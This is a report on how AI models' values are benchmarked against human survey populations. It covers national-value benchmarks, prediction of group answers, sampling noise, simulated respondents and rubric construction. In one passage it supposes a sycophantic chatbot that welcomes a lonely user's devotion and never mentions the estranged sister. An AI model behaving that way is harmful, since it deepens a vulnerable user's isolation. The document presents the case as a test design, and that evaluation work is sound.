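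Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. A model that writes percentages can shift by a few points, while a model that picks one option can only keep or change its answer. Liu and colleagues also chose countries that the survey had covered in a single language, and languages such as Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese are each fairly clearly associated with one country. In their language-only test, Wedgwood and colleagues compared model answers in Arabic with the combined answers of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans. Neither study separates the effects of these differences.

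Models answer differently depending on the language of the prompt. When Wedgwood and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 in languages other than English, its answers moved by 0.137 on average, but their distance from the human answers stayed almost the same (0.337 in English and 0.341 in other languages). *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports a similar effect on political neutrality, which shifted with the prompt's language across 14 topics. A gap between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another, so no language had a fixed political lean. A test builder who wants a model to answer for a particular country should therefore name the country rather than rely on the language to imply it.

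### National values taken from the news

*Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes NaVAB, the National Values Alignment Benchmark, which covers China, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. It draws on what the researchers call official media sources, not on surveys. The sources for China include the foreign ministry's website, the *People's Daily* and Hong Kong government press releases. For the United States they are CNN and *The New York Times*, and for the United Kingdom the BBC.

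The researchers sorted millions of articles into topics, then used GPT-4 to pick out the topics that involve values and to extract statements from the articles. Statements from the same country sometimes conflicted, so the researchers identified the "dominant value stance" of each source and removed statements that deviated from it. GPT-4 then wrote a question and a reversed version of each remaining statement. A model scores a point when its answer agrees with the original statement.

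A public survey would have kept the conflicting views. For example, GlobalOpinionQA counts the large minority of Americans who chose a strong economy over a good democracy. NaVAB's procedure would tend to delete such a minority view and mark a model wrong for expressing it. So NaVAB measures agreement with the prevailing views of certain publishers, which may differ from what a country's people think. Several of the Chinese publishers are organs of the state or the Communist Party.

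Some of the material is also old. The *New York Times* articles date from 2000 to 2007. The German articles come from a collection that Majstorovic's *Public Domain Newspapers (German)* describes as text scanned from historical newspapers, so they reveal little about what Germans think today.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that media may not capture the diverse views of a nation's people. But they found that models agreed about equally with media outlets' own statements and with statements the outlets quoted from others, and they took this as a sign that individuals' values largely match those of the media. This is weak evidence because the outlets chose whom to quote.

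NaVAB's most useful result is that models' scores depend on the format of the test. Most models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 when they chose between a statement and its reversal, but most scored between 0.4 and 0.5 when they answered the question freely and GPT judged which statement the answer was closer to. Claude 3.5, for example, fell from 0.916 to 0.495 on quoted American statements.

Choosing at random between two opposites would score 0.5. If the judge always had to choose one, the free answers agreed with the supposed national values about as often as chance would predict. If the judge could reject both, many free answers took neither side. Either way, the multiple-choice score was a poor predictor of what the models wrote. Shi and colleagues still call the two methods consistent because the drop was similar across models and nations.

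### A working leaderboard: Value Compass

Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and several universities run a public ranking of models by their values. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Compass Benchmarks*, describe a version with 33 models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. It scores each model on 27 dimensions from four systems:

- ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, security and self-direction
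- five moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty
- six traits that researchers derived from language models themselves
- six areas of safety, such as toxic content

A language model writes test prompts, the ranked models answer them freely rather than filling in a questionnaire, and other language models identify the values in the replies. One prompt is about innovative and traditional teaching methods. In the researchers' example, o3-mini favoured learning by experience, which counts towards self-direction and stimulation, while DeepSeek-R1 favoured standard instruction, which counts towards conformity.

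The prompt generator is designed to produce questions that bring out values and on which the models differ as much as possible. This avoids near-identical scores, but it probably makes the gaps between models larger than a user would notice in ordinary conversations. The organisers generate new prompts when new models appear, so scores may not be comparable from one year to the next.

By default, the site ranks models by their average score over all the dimensions in a system. Users can choose the dimensions, weight them or change the formula, which can reverse the order. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on care and 0.3 on fairness, while another scores 0.6 and 0.55. The first has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.575, but ranking models by their lowest score puts the second ahead, 0.55 to 0.3.

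The average is especially hard to interpret for Schwartz's values, because it isn't clear that more is better. A model that expresses more desire for power, or more conformity, gains points towards its ranking. The separate country comparison is therefore more informative. It correlates the model's scores on the ten values with each country's scores from the European Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Yao and colleagues say that it covers only a few cultures, because reliable data are hard to get for the rest. It also reduces each country to one profile, so it doesn't show disagreement among its people.

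### How much the method changes the answer

Libovický notes from earlier research that differences in wording, option order and answer format can all change a model's survey answers. His own experiments concern decoding, which is how software turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, while sampling picks words at random according to their probabilities. If a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 55% and the alternative 45%, greedy decoding produces "acceptable" every time, but repeated sampling produces roughly a 55–45 split.

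Libovický gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech. He had them either reply with a number alone or reason step by step before giving the number. The table shows the average squared difference between each model's answers to the English questions and Americans' answers.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
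|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the distance between the American and British publics on the same measure is 0.009, and between Germans and Iranians it is 0.069, the largest gap among the six countries he compared. With reasoning, Mistral looks about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other when its answers are sampled, but it is further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians when decoding is greedy. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each come first in at least one column, so any of the three could rank as the most American model on the same questions.

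Libovický also introduces a measure of whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do. People who want religion to have a stronger role in society, for example, may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, once across survey respondents and once across repeated runs of the model, and measures the distance between the two sets of correlations. This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations, and from about 1.1 to 2.1 for the models. The Mistral setting that best matched the survey averages had a distance of 1.62, so a model can reproduce a country's average answers without reproducing the correlations between them.

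He recommends letting models reason first, sampling at least 100 answers, and reporting several measures, including the new one. Most earlier studies sampled between one and ten answers. His results support the advice on sampling well, but they support the advice on reasoning less, since reasoning roughly doubled EuroLLM's distance when answers were sampled. A closer match also doesn't prove that a setting is more accurate. His better argument is that reasoning and sampling are closer to how people use chatbots.

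All four models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may answer more consistently. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the models' scores for different countries hardly changed relative to each other, with correlations of 0.966 to 0.997 between the original and shuffled results. This suggests that option order matters little, at least when models write percentages and the scores average over many questions. Shuffling the options doesn't test whether the answers predict anything outside the survey.

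A model's questionnaire answers may not reflect how it behaves in use. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models' answers on established questionnaires with how likely they are to produce different replies to realistic requests. The models answered related questionnaire items consistently, which other researchers had read as a sign of stable dispositions, but their replies did not show the same consistency. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) calls the use of self-report questionnaires on models heavily contested, and instead tests models on concrete dilemmas that call for advice. Yao and colleagues found that two older models scored implausibly well on moral questionnaires and much worse when they wrote freely.

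Forcing models to choose an answer is part of the problem. Wedgwood and colleagues told models to use only the listed options and to choose the closest one if unsure. A chatbot discussing abortion or immigration with a user has no such list, and can describe several views or ask what the user thinks.

### Comparing people with models' free replies

A Meta study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), asked people about chatbot replies instead of using a questionnaire. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples designed to be nationally representative. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and showed each person 20 of them, each with four possible replies. One reply was balanced, two took opposite sides on some value, and the fourth was a Meta model's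 default reply.

The analysis uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which prioritize individual autonomy. For example, if a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a traditional reply might appeal to the user's faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

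In all five countries, people's preferences centred on "balanced", with substantial minorities in every direction. The researchers had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to judge which values the replies expressed. Every model's English replies fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people had preferences in the region the models covered. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

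Part of the difference in variety comes from the design. Each person's position is an average over perhaps seven requests per dimension, while each model's is an average over about three times as many, so chance adds more variation among people than among models. People also chose among replies written to be far apart, whereas the models responded freely. But neither effect explains why all 21 models were on the same side. The judge's errors also seem unlikely to explain such a uniform tilt, since it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

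The models could write the missing replies when asked to. When the researchers sampled four replies to a request in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and survival values in 30%. When they asked a model for four replies that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons between replies by people in the same five countries. Varied replies matter for any test built on preferences, because people can choose only from the replies they are shown.

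### Whether an assistant should resemble a population

Researchers who use resemblance scores disagree about whether a high score is good. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model should ideally match the average human distribution, since no model can match every country at once. Durmus and colleagues make no claim about the right level of representation. Wedgwood and colleagues say that a better score doesn't make a model morally or politically correct, and that nobody should treat the survey answers as a social ideal.

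The case for measuring resemblance is strongest when a model gives everybody the same kind of answer. If a grieving user in Brazil would value a reply that mentions faith, but every leading chatbot gives a secular one by default, a resemblance score can detect the mismatch. The score can also reveal a bias that developers didn't intend, as GlobalOpinionQA did.

However, making an assistant match a population's answers would have odd consequences. The surveys include questions on whether men make better business executives than women, and whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. If 40% of a country's people agree that men make better executives, a model that matched the country perfectly would have to tell 40% of its users so, more or less at random. Few of those users would want this, even among those who agree with the statement. The world average that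 Liu and colleagues propose has the same problem, and it may not match any actual country.

Matching each user to a country is no better, because people within a country differ so much. A secular Egyptian who writes in Arabic would get answers suited to the average Egyptian. Wedgwood and colleagues also question whether a model should infer anything about a user's values from their language.

The resemblance between a model's answers and a population's is therefore more useful as a diagnostic than as a goal. A low score for Egypt is a good reason to look at how a model talks to Egyptians, but raising the score would not by itself make the model more useful to them. When someone asks what Egyptians think, the answer should match the survey, so the model has to know the distribution of responses without adopting it as its own view.

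## Testing whether a model can predict how a group would answer

In a prediction test, a model predicts how other people would answer, whether or not it would give the same answers itself. The test is easier to defend than a resemblance test because its designers don't have to argue that a good assistant should share a population's opinions. It is also the natural test for organisations that already use models in place of survey respondents.

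### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

In engineering, a digital twin is a virtual copy of something physical, such as a jet engine. The Collective Intelligence Project uses the term for a model that stands in for a person or group. It gives the example of a government using such a model to predict how rural voters would react to a climate policy. If the prediction is wrong, the policy may fail or cause an unexpected backlash.

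In 2025, the Project introduced its Digital Twin Evaluation Framework, which uses Global Dialogues data. The organisers tell the model a segment's traits, such as region, age, religion, and urban or rural setting, and some of the segment's real answers to other questions. They then compare the model's predicted distribution of answers to an unseen question with the real distribution.

The framework has three aims. "Accuracy" is how well the model predicts a group's answers, "adaptability" is whether it makes good use of new context about the group, and "representativeness" is whether it predicts all populations equally well. A model could achieve representativeness by predicting everyone equally badly, so that measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

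The Project plans a leaderboard, and its review of 2025 describes the framework as deployed on Weval. But its public descriptions give no scoring formula, baselines, minimum segment size or results for any model. WAPOR, the World Association for Public Opinion Research, advertised a webinar on the framework in February 2026 with the Project's Evan Hadfield, but its announcement omits these details too. They matter because they can determine which models, and which groups, appear to do well.

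### How small segments distort the scores

If a segment is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and the survey reached 20 of its members, the standard error of the survey result is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. A model that predicts 50% is right about the segment, but its prediction will differ from the survey result by about 9 points on average. This average is the standard error multiplied by √(2/π), or about 0.8. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) uses the same approximation. The table shows how this gap shrinks as segments grow.

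| Respondents in the segment | Standard error (points) | Average apparent error of a perfect prediction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

An average country has 14 to 20 participants in a wave of Global Dialogues, and perhaps one or two of them would be urban women aged 18 to 25. Combining waves makes such segments larger, but only for questions that the Project repeats.

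If two models predict the same segments, sampling error affects both, and with enough questions the better model should still score better. Comparisons between segments are less reliable. Suppose a model's predictions are off by 5 points for both a segment of 1,000 people and a segment of 20, with opinion close to evenly split in each. Sampling error would raise its typical (root-mean-square) measured error to 5.2 points for the large segment and 12.2 for the small one. On a leaderboard, the model would appear to predict the smaller group much less accurately. Organisers often found the small segments hard to reach, so this difference could be mistaken for bias against them.

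With squared errors, researchers can subtract the expected sampling noise. The small segment's apparent squared error is 150, of which 125 is expected noise, leaving 25, the square of 5. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction for its weekly polls. For other measures, researchers can estimate a noise ceiling, which is the score a perfect predictor would get on average. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) does so by simulating two independent survey samples for each group and testing one against the other. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), sampling noise made up about a fifth of the measured variation between societies, so even perfect predictions would have had an average correlation of only 0.90 with the survey.

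Researchers have set quite low minimum group sizes. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) kept groups with more than 10 respondents, and *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) required at least 20. A minimum of 100 seems more reasonable for publishing a single segment's score, because a perfect prediction would then appear to be off by only about 4 points on average. Smaller segments can still count towards a model's overall average if the organisers correct for noise and publish the uncertainty. Asking the same 20 people more questions helps less than it seems to, because if they happen to be unusually religious for their segment, many of their answers will be off in related ways.

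The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework can overstate how well a model predicts a segment's answers if the context and the target answers come from the same people. Suppose the 20 respondents happen to like technology more than the rest of their segment. Their earlier answers will reflect this, so a model can use them to match the sample without predicting the whole segment any better. Organisers could avoid this by taking the context from half of the respondents and scoring against the other half, but that makes small samples even smaller.

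### What a good predictor should beat

An error of 8 points means little without something to compare it with. Bang and colleagues express a model's accuracy as a number of people. A model is "worth" *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people:

*r* = *V* / *G*

Here *G* is the model's average squared error, summed over the answer options, and *V* is the average variance of one person's answer. For a question that splits people 60% to 40%, *V* is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4², or 0.48.

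They tested 16 models on 961 questions from seven older survey programmes. These are the results, along with three simple baselines that need no model:

| Prediction | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| The same share for every option | 4 |
| The average real answer to other questions with the same options | 8 |
| Another population's real answer to the same question | 10 |
| The five small open models | 6 to 8 |
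| GPT-6 Astra | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 |

For an average question, copying the answer from a different population beat every open model tested. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models were trained, the models' scores ranged from 7 to 49 respondents. The scores were probably higher because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better.

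A segment's answers can also be predicted from the whole population's result, which is a more demanding baseline. In weekly American polls, this baseline was worth 15 members of the segment on average, while the best model was worth 27 alone and 163 when researchers gave it the overall result. If a model fails to beat the overall result, there is no evidence that it captures what makes the segment different. When organisers repeat a question, the previous wave is an even tougher baseline. In the weekly polls it was worth 286 respondents, while models without it were worth 18 to 86.

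When a survey includes 20 people from a segment, a model as accurate as a sample of 27 respondents would, on average, be closer to the segment's true opinion than the survey used to grade it. More than half of the model's apparent squared error would come from error in the survey.

### SimBench

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the best-developed public benchmark for predicting groups' answers. It combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets, all in English, include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests. The paper tests 45 models, the newest from spring 2025.

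The score compares a model's prediction with the simplest baseline, an equal share for every option:

*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*))

*P* is the real answer distribution, *Q* is the prediction and *U* is the equal split. TVD (total variation distance) is the share of people who would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a group splits 20%, 30% and 50% over three options, and a model predicts 30%, 30% and 40%. The prediction is off by 10% of the group and an equal split would be off by about 17%, so the model scores 40. In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula fails when the real answers are evenly split.

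The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which means those ten did worse than the equal split. Larger models tended to do better, but letting models reason for longer made little difference.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The tuned versions predicted up to 40 points better where people largely agreed, but worse where people were most divided. This is a drawback for evaluations about values, which tend to focus on divisive questions.

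A second part of SimBench has 6,343 test cases about groups whose members share one trait. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3.1 points lower on these groups than on whole populations answering the same questions. Across the top models, the drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for politics and 1.2 for gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop would probably be smaller on a typical survey. They left out groups defined by several traits because the samples were too small.

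Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on such groups using 15 waves of a large American survey panel. Among real people, the effects of two traits roughly add up. If Republicans and Black Americans each differ from the average in some way, Black Republicans tend to show both differences.

To see whether models combine traits like this, the researchers compared a model's errors for a two-trait group with its errors for each trait alone. If the model used both traits, its errors for the pair should resemble the sum of its errors for the two traits. In 75% to 81% of cases, the errors for a single trait were a closer match than the sum. Chance partly explains this, since a single trait was also the closer match in 40% of artificial cases where both traits counted fully. But in artificial cases where only one trait counted, the figure was 84%, which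 is much closer to the models' results.

The models most often dropped race and religion, which had the strongest effects on real people's opinions. The result covers only American surveys from 2017 to 2021. If it holds elsewhere, a model prompted with "urban women aged 18 to 25" may be predicting the answers of women in general, or of young people in general. A leaderboard built on segments should therefore test whether adding a trait to the profile improves the prediction.

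### Whether past answers help

The evidence on the framework's second aim, use of context, is more encouraging. On 246 questions from weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents when its prompt included no real answers, 38.5 when it included results from three other questions in the same survey, and 50.5 when it included half the survey. Combining it with 12 other models added only 1.5 respondents, as Bang and colleagues found, because the models mostly made the same mistakes.

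The gain depended heavily on which answers the prompt included. Surveys often include sets of near-identical questions, such as ratings of several politicians. When the prompt included an answer to another question from the same set, the strongest models' worth rose more than fivefold. Otherwise, the worth of four strong models rose by 28% to 41%.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's published example, the questions about bonds with pets, fictional characters and chatbots seem to belong to one set, so a model might do well mainly by adjusting the numbers in the prompt. A fair test would include a baseline that copies the segment's answer to the most similar question, and would report separate scores for questions with and without a closely related question in the prompt.

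Past answers also seem to help predict people's views even when their demographic traits are known. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) used data from an online debate platform to predict people's positions. Demographic traits and earlier positions each improved the predictions, and using both usually worked best.

### Whether models predict all countries equally well

The August 2026 study by Jian and colleagues is the closest published test of the framework's third aim. It used 160 World Values Survey questions and 2,420 groups in 59 countries, each defined by country and two of gender, age, education and income. Nine open models from the Llama, Mistral, GLM and Qwen families predicted each group's answers. The researchers used Jensen-Shannon divergence to score how closely each prediction matched the group's real distribution of answers, then averaged the scores by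 country.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.538 to 0.739. The researchers measured equality by dividing the standard deviation of each model's country scores by their mean, so a model that predicted every country equally well would get 0. GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model but one of the less equal, at 0.0486. ChatGLM3-6B was the most equal, at 0.0286. A ranking by average accuracy alone would not show this difference in equality.

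Most models were more accurate for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better-rated governance. These advantages usually go together, so the correlations can't show which one matters. Accuracy was higher for Australia, North America and Europe, and lower for Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

Some of the errors were large. More than 95% of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but GLM-4-9B predicted around 40% for both. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security. When prompted in English, Qwen2.5-72B predicted that all of them would choose freedom, even though the prompt named the country. When prompted in Arabic, it predicted that 79% would choose security. Using local languages often improved accuracy, but for some models the gains went mainly to certain language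 groups, which shifted the inequality to other groups.

Giving the models each group's real answers to three related questions helped more consistently, improving equality for almost every model. With one method of choosing the questions, GLM-4-9B's inequality fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255. However, this approach only works for groups that someone has already surveyed.

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer commercial ones may be more even across countries. Answers from groups with only slightly more than 10 members are also very noisy, which would distort the comparison if such groups are more common in some countries.

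### From groups to individuals

The Collective Intelligence Project hopes that its framework will also show users whether a model is a reliable proxy for their own interests, for example in a negotiation. Predicting a group's answers does not establish this, because a model could match the group's percentages perfectly and still assign the answers to the wrong people.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a language model could predict individuals' answers. They built a digital twin of each American participant by giving the model the person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the participants and asked the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

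| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Twins given 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic traits. The extra information did improve the correlation, which measures whether twins give higher answers for people who gave higher answers themselves, but the correlation was still weak. Random answers get an accuracy of 0.63, so 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, which is another reason for leaderboards to publish baselines.

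Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that digital twins could reproduce average results while revealing little about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal information improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a study needed. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that some prompt changes improve predictions of individuals' answers but make the predicted distribution for the group less accurate. Testing a model as a proxy for one person therefore requires comparing its answers with that person's own later answers.

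### Filling gaps with simulated respondents

If models can predict survey results, organisers might use them where they have too few people. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues point out that surveys are slow and expensive. The team trained models on country-level results from two global surveys. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), this training made predictions more accurate even for countries and questions outside the training data.

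Bang and colleagues show that if a model is as informative as *r* respondents, combining it with *n* real ones, with the right weight, is as accurate as surveying *n* + *r* people. In their tests, a combination of models made 5 real respondents as informative as 29, 20 as informative as 43, and 100 as informative as 123. The proportional gain is largest for the smallest samples, so segments with few respondents seem to benefit most.

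But the right weight depends on how accurate the model is for that particular population. Suppose organisers have 20 respondents from a rural segment and count the model as 23 more, because its predictions are on average as accurate as a sample of 23 people. If the model is only as accurate as 5 people for this segment, the combined estimate is about as accurate as a sample of 15, which is worse than using the 20 respondents alone. To discover this, the organisers would need real answers from similar people, which they lack.

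Most of the evidence suggests that models predict answers less well in poorly surveyed places. Even the best model in the study by Bang and colleagues was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA. It was worth 345 on the American General Social Survey, though it may have memorised some of those results. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on individual respondents from an international survey programme and found that accuracy was generally lower for Africans than for Europeans, North Americans and people in Oceania.

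On SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 47.8 on Afrobarometer and 44.5 on the European Social Survey, but only 19.6 on Latinobarómetro. The datasets ask different questions, so these scores don't isolate the effect of region, but they suggest that a model's weak spots are hard to guess from a region's wealth or internet access. The Afrobarometer score also covers only African countries that have a regular survey. If nobody has surveyed a population, there are no results to check a simulation against.

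Even a small human sample may be safer to rely on than a model's predictions. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with World Values Survey respondents and found that very small or demographically skewed human samples came closer to the population's answers than the models did. The newer models that Bang and colleagues tested would be more accurate on average than a sample of five people. But half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst, so a good average doesn't make it reliable on a single important question.

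Specialised training may help. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, a model adapted using data from social science experiments. On 15 experiments outside its training data, its average error in predicting the distribution of answers was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the other models tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. This result does not show whether the advantage would carry over to people who rarely appear in such experiments.

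Agreement between several models does not make a prediction reliable. Bang and colleagues found that when the best model in their study missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. They advise organisers to reserve human interviews for underrepresented groups and high-stakes questions.

Hu and colleagues warn that replacing people with simulations takes away marginalised communities' chance to shape decisions that affect them, and better accuracy would not remove this objection. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also advises against substituting simulated answers for public consultation, although it develops a simulation method itself. A model that predicts the percentages for a survey's fixed questions cannot consent or object on a villager's behalf, or raise a concern that the organisers never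 considered, as a villager answering the survey could.

Using simulated answers as the standard would also undermine a leaderboard, because models would earn points for matching the simulator even when it is wrong.

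## Turning what people say into test prompts and scoring criteria

A criteria test looks at what a chatbot tells a lonely user, unlike resemblance and prediction tests. Organisers check the response against a rubric, a set of weighted criteria describing what a good or bad response does. They make several decisions when turning public statements into a rubric, and other reasonable decisions could rank a different model first.

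### Collecting and grouping statements

Suppose organisers ask people who use companion chatbots and people who avoid them how a chatbot should treat lonely users. One participant writes, "A chatbot should be kind to lonely people, but it shouldn't take the place of their friends." Another writes, "There's nothing wrong with loving a chatbot." Many others make the same points in different words, so the organisers group the statements by meaning, often with a language model's help, and keep one wording for each point.

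Sorting statements takes more judgement than it seems to. The first participant made two points, and if the organisers file the statement only under "chatbots shouldn't replace friends", they lose the request for kindness.

Even careful readers can label the same statement differently. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) collects 699 statements in five languages on subjects such as immigration and surrogacy, taken from governments, news agencies and similar bodies. From a team of five, three researchers labelled the values in each statement. For one that called for international action against "LGBTphobic legislation", two chose the label "anti-discrimination", while the third added "sexuality equality" and "gender inclusivity". The team flagged about 15% of the statements for discussion and settled the open questions in a meeting. All five labellers were White and lived in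 the United States, Britain or the European Union, so a more varied team might have flagged more.

### Selecting statements by bridging agreement

Organisers then decide which statements have enough support to keep. Under a simple majority rule, the larger group can win whenever the groups disagree. Some projects look instead for bridging agreement, or shared support from groups that usually disagree. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* uses it to find consensus quickly in Remesh sessions, and the Collective Intelligence Project lists it among its methods for Global Dialogues.

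One way to measure bridging agreement is to multiply together the share of each group that agrees. With two groups, the product is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, both agree. The figures in this table are invented, and the average counts both groups equally.

| Statement | Companion users who agree | Avoiders who agree | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot should be kind to lonely people but not take the place of their friends | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
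| There's nothing wrong with loving a chatbot | 90% | 20% | 55% | 0.18 |
| A chatbot should keep reminding lonely users that it is a machine | 40% | 95% | 67.5% | 0.38 |

The statements about kindness and love have similar averages, but the product is twice as high for kindness, which most people in both groups support. With this formula, though, strong support in one group can make up for weak support in the other. The statement about reminders has the highest product because nearly all avoiders agree with it, even though most companion users don't. Ranking statements by the lower of the two groups' shares would avoid this problem and put kindness first, with 60% against 40% for reminders.

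Both rules rank the statement about love last, although 90% of the people with the most experience of such bonds agree with it. The finished rubric doesn't show that the groups disagreed.

Bridging also protects only the groups that the organisers compare. Suppose villagers make up a tenth of each group, and 90% of them want chatbots to suggest talking to a religious leader, compared with 30% of everyone else. Support is 36% in each group and the product of the two is about 0.13, so the organisers would probably drop the idea without noticing that villagers wanted it. The statements that remain tend to be general, because people who agree that a chatbot should be kind may disagree about what kindness requires.

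*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related standard to whole responses. It defines a politically neutral AI as one whose answers on controversial issues win balanced approval from the opposing sides, and it tests the idea with 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 participants. Balance and bridging can favour different answers. If 70% of one side and 50% of the other approve of an answer, the product of the approval rates is 0.35. An answer that 55% of each side approve of is more balanced, but its product is lower, at 0.30. Asking people to judge whole responses avoids the need for a rubric, but each new model needs new human ratings.

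### From a statement to a score

The organisers in the example keep the statement about kindness and now need a prompt that tests whether a model acts on it. They could use a message from a user who talks to the chatbot every night, feels that nobody else understands, and has stopped answering a sister's calls. A sycophantic model could welcome the user's devotion and never mention the sister. This prompt is better than asking "Should chatbots replace friends?", which would only reveal the model's stated opinion.

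Next, the organisers divide the statement into checkable criteria and weight each one. An LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's response, then scores how fully the response meets each criterion. Here the judge can award 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds kindly to the user's loneliness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encourages the user to keep in touch with other people | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
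| Does not present itself as a replacement for friends or family | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The score is the weighted average:

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ = 2.75 / 4 = 0.69

With equal weights, the same response would score 0.75. The participant never said that contact with other people matters twice as much as kindness, so the six-point difference comes from the organisers' choice of weights. The judge has an even larger effect, since changing its verdict on contact by one step would change the score by 12.5 points.

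The criterion about contact is also narrower than the statement behind it. A response that asks why the user has stopped answering the sister's calls would score badly because it doesn't encourage contact, even though asking would be wise if the sister is abusive. The organisers could reword the criterion to accept either approach, then ask participants whether the new wording still expresses what they meant.

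One prompt covers only one situation. People who want a chatbot to be gentle with a widower may want it to be firmer with a 14-year-old, so a fuller test would vary the user and repeat the scoring.

### How Weval runs a test

Weval, the Collective Intelligence Project's platform, automates the later steps. Anyone can propose a test by writing a "blueprint", a text file that lists the prompts, the models to test and the criteria. Weval's public blueprint repository explains the format. They can write each criterion in plain language for an LLM judge or as a mechanical check, such as whether a response contains a certain phrase or has between 50 and 100 words. Mechanical checks give the same result every time, but a search for "call your sister" would miss a paraphrase such as "give her a ring".

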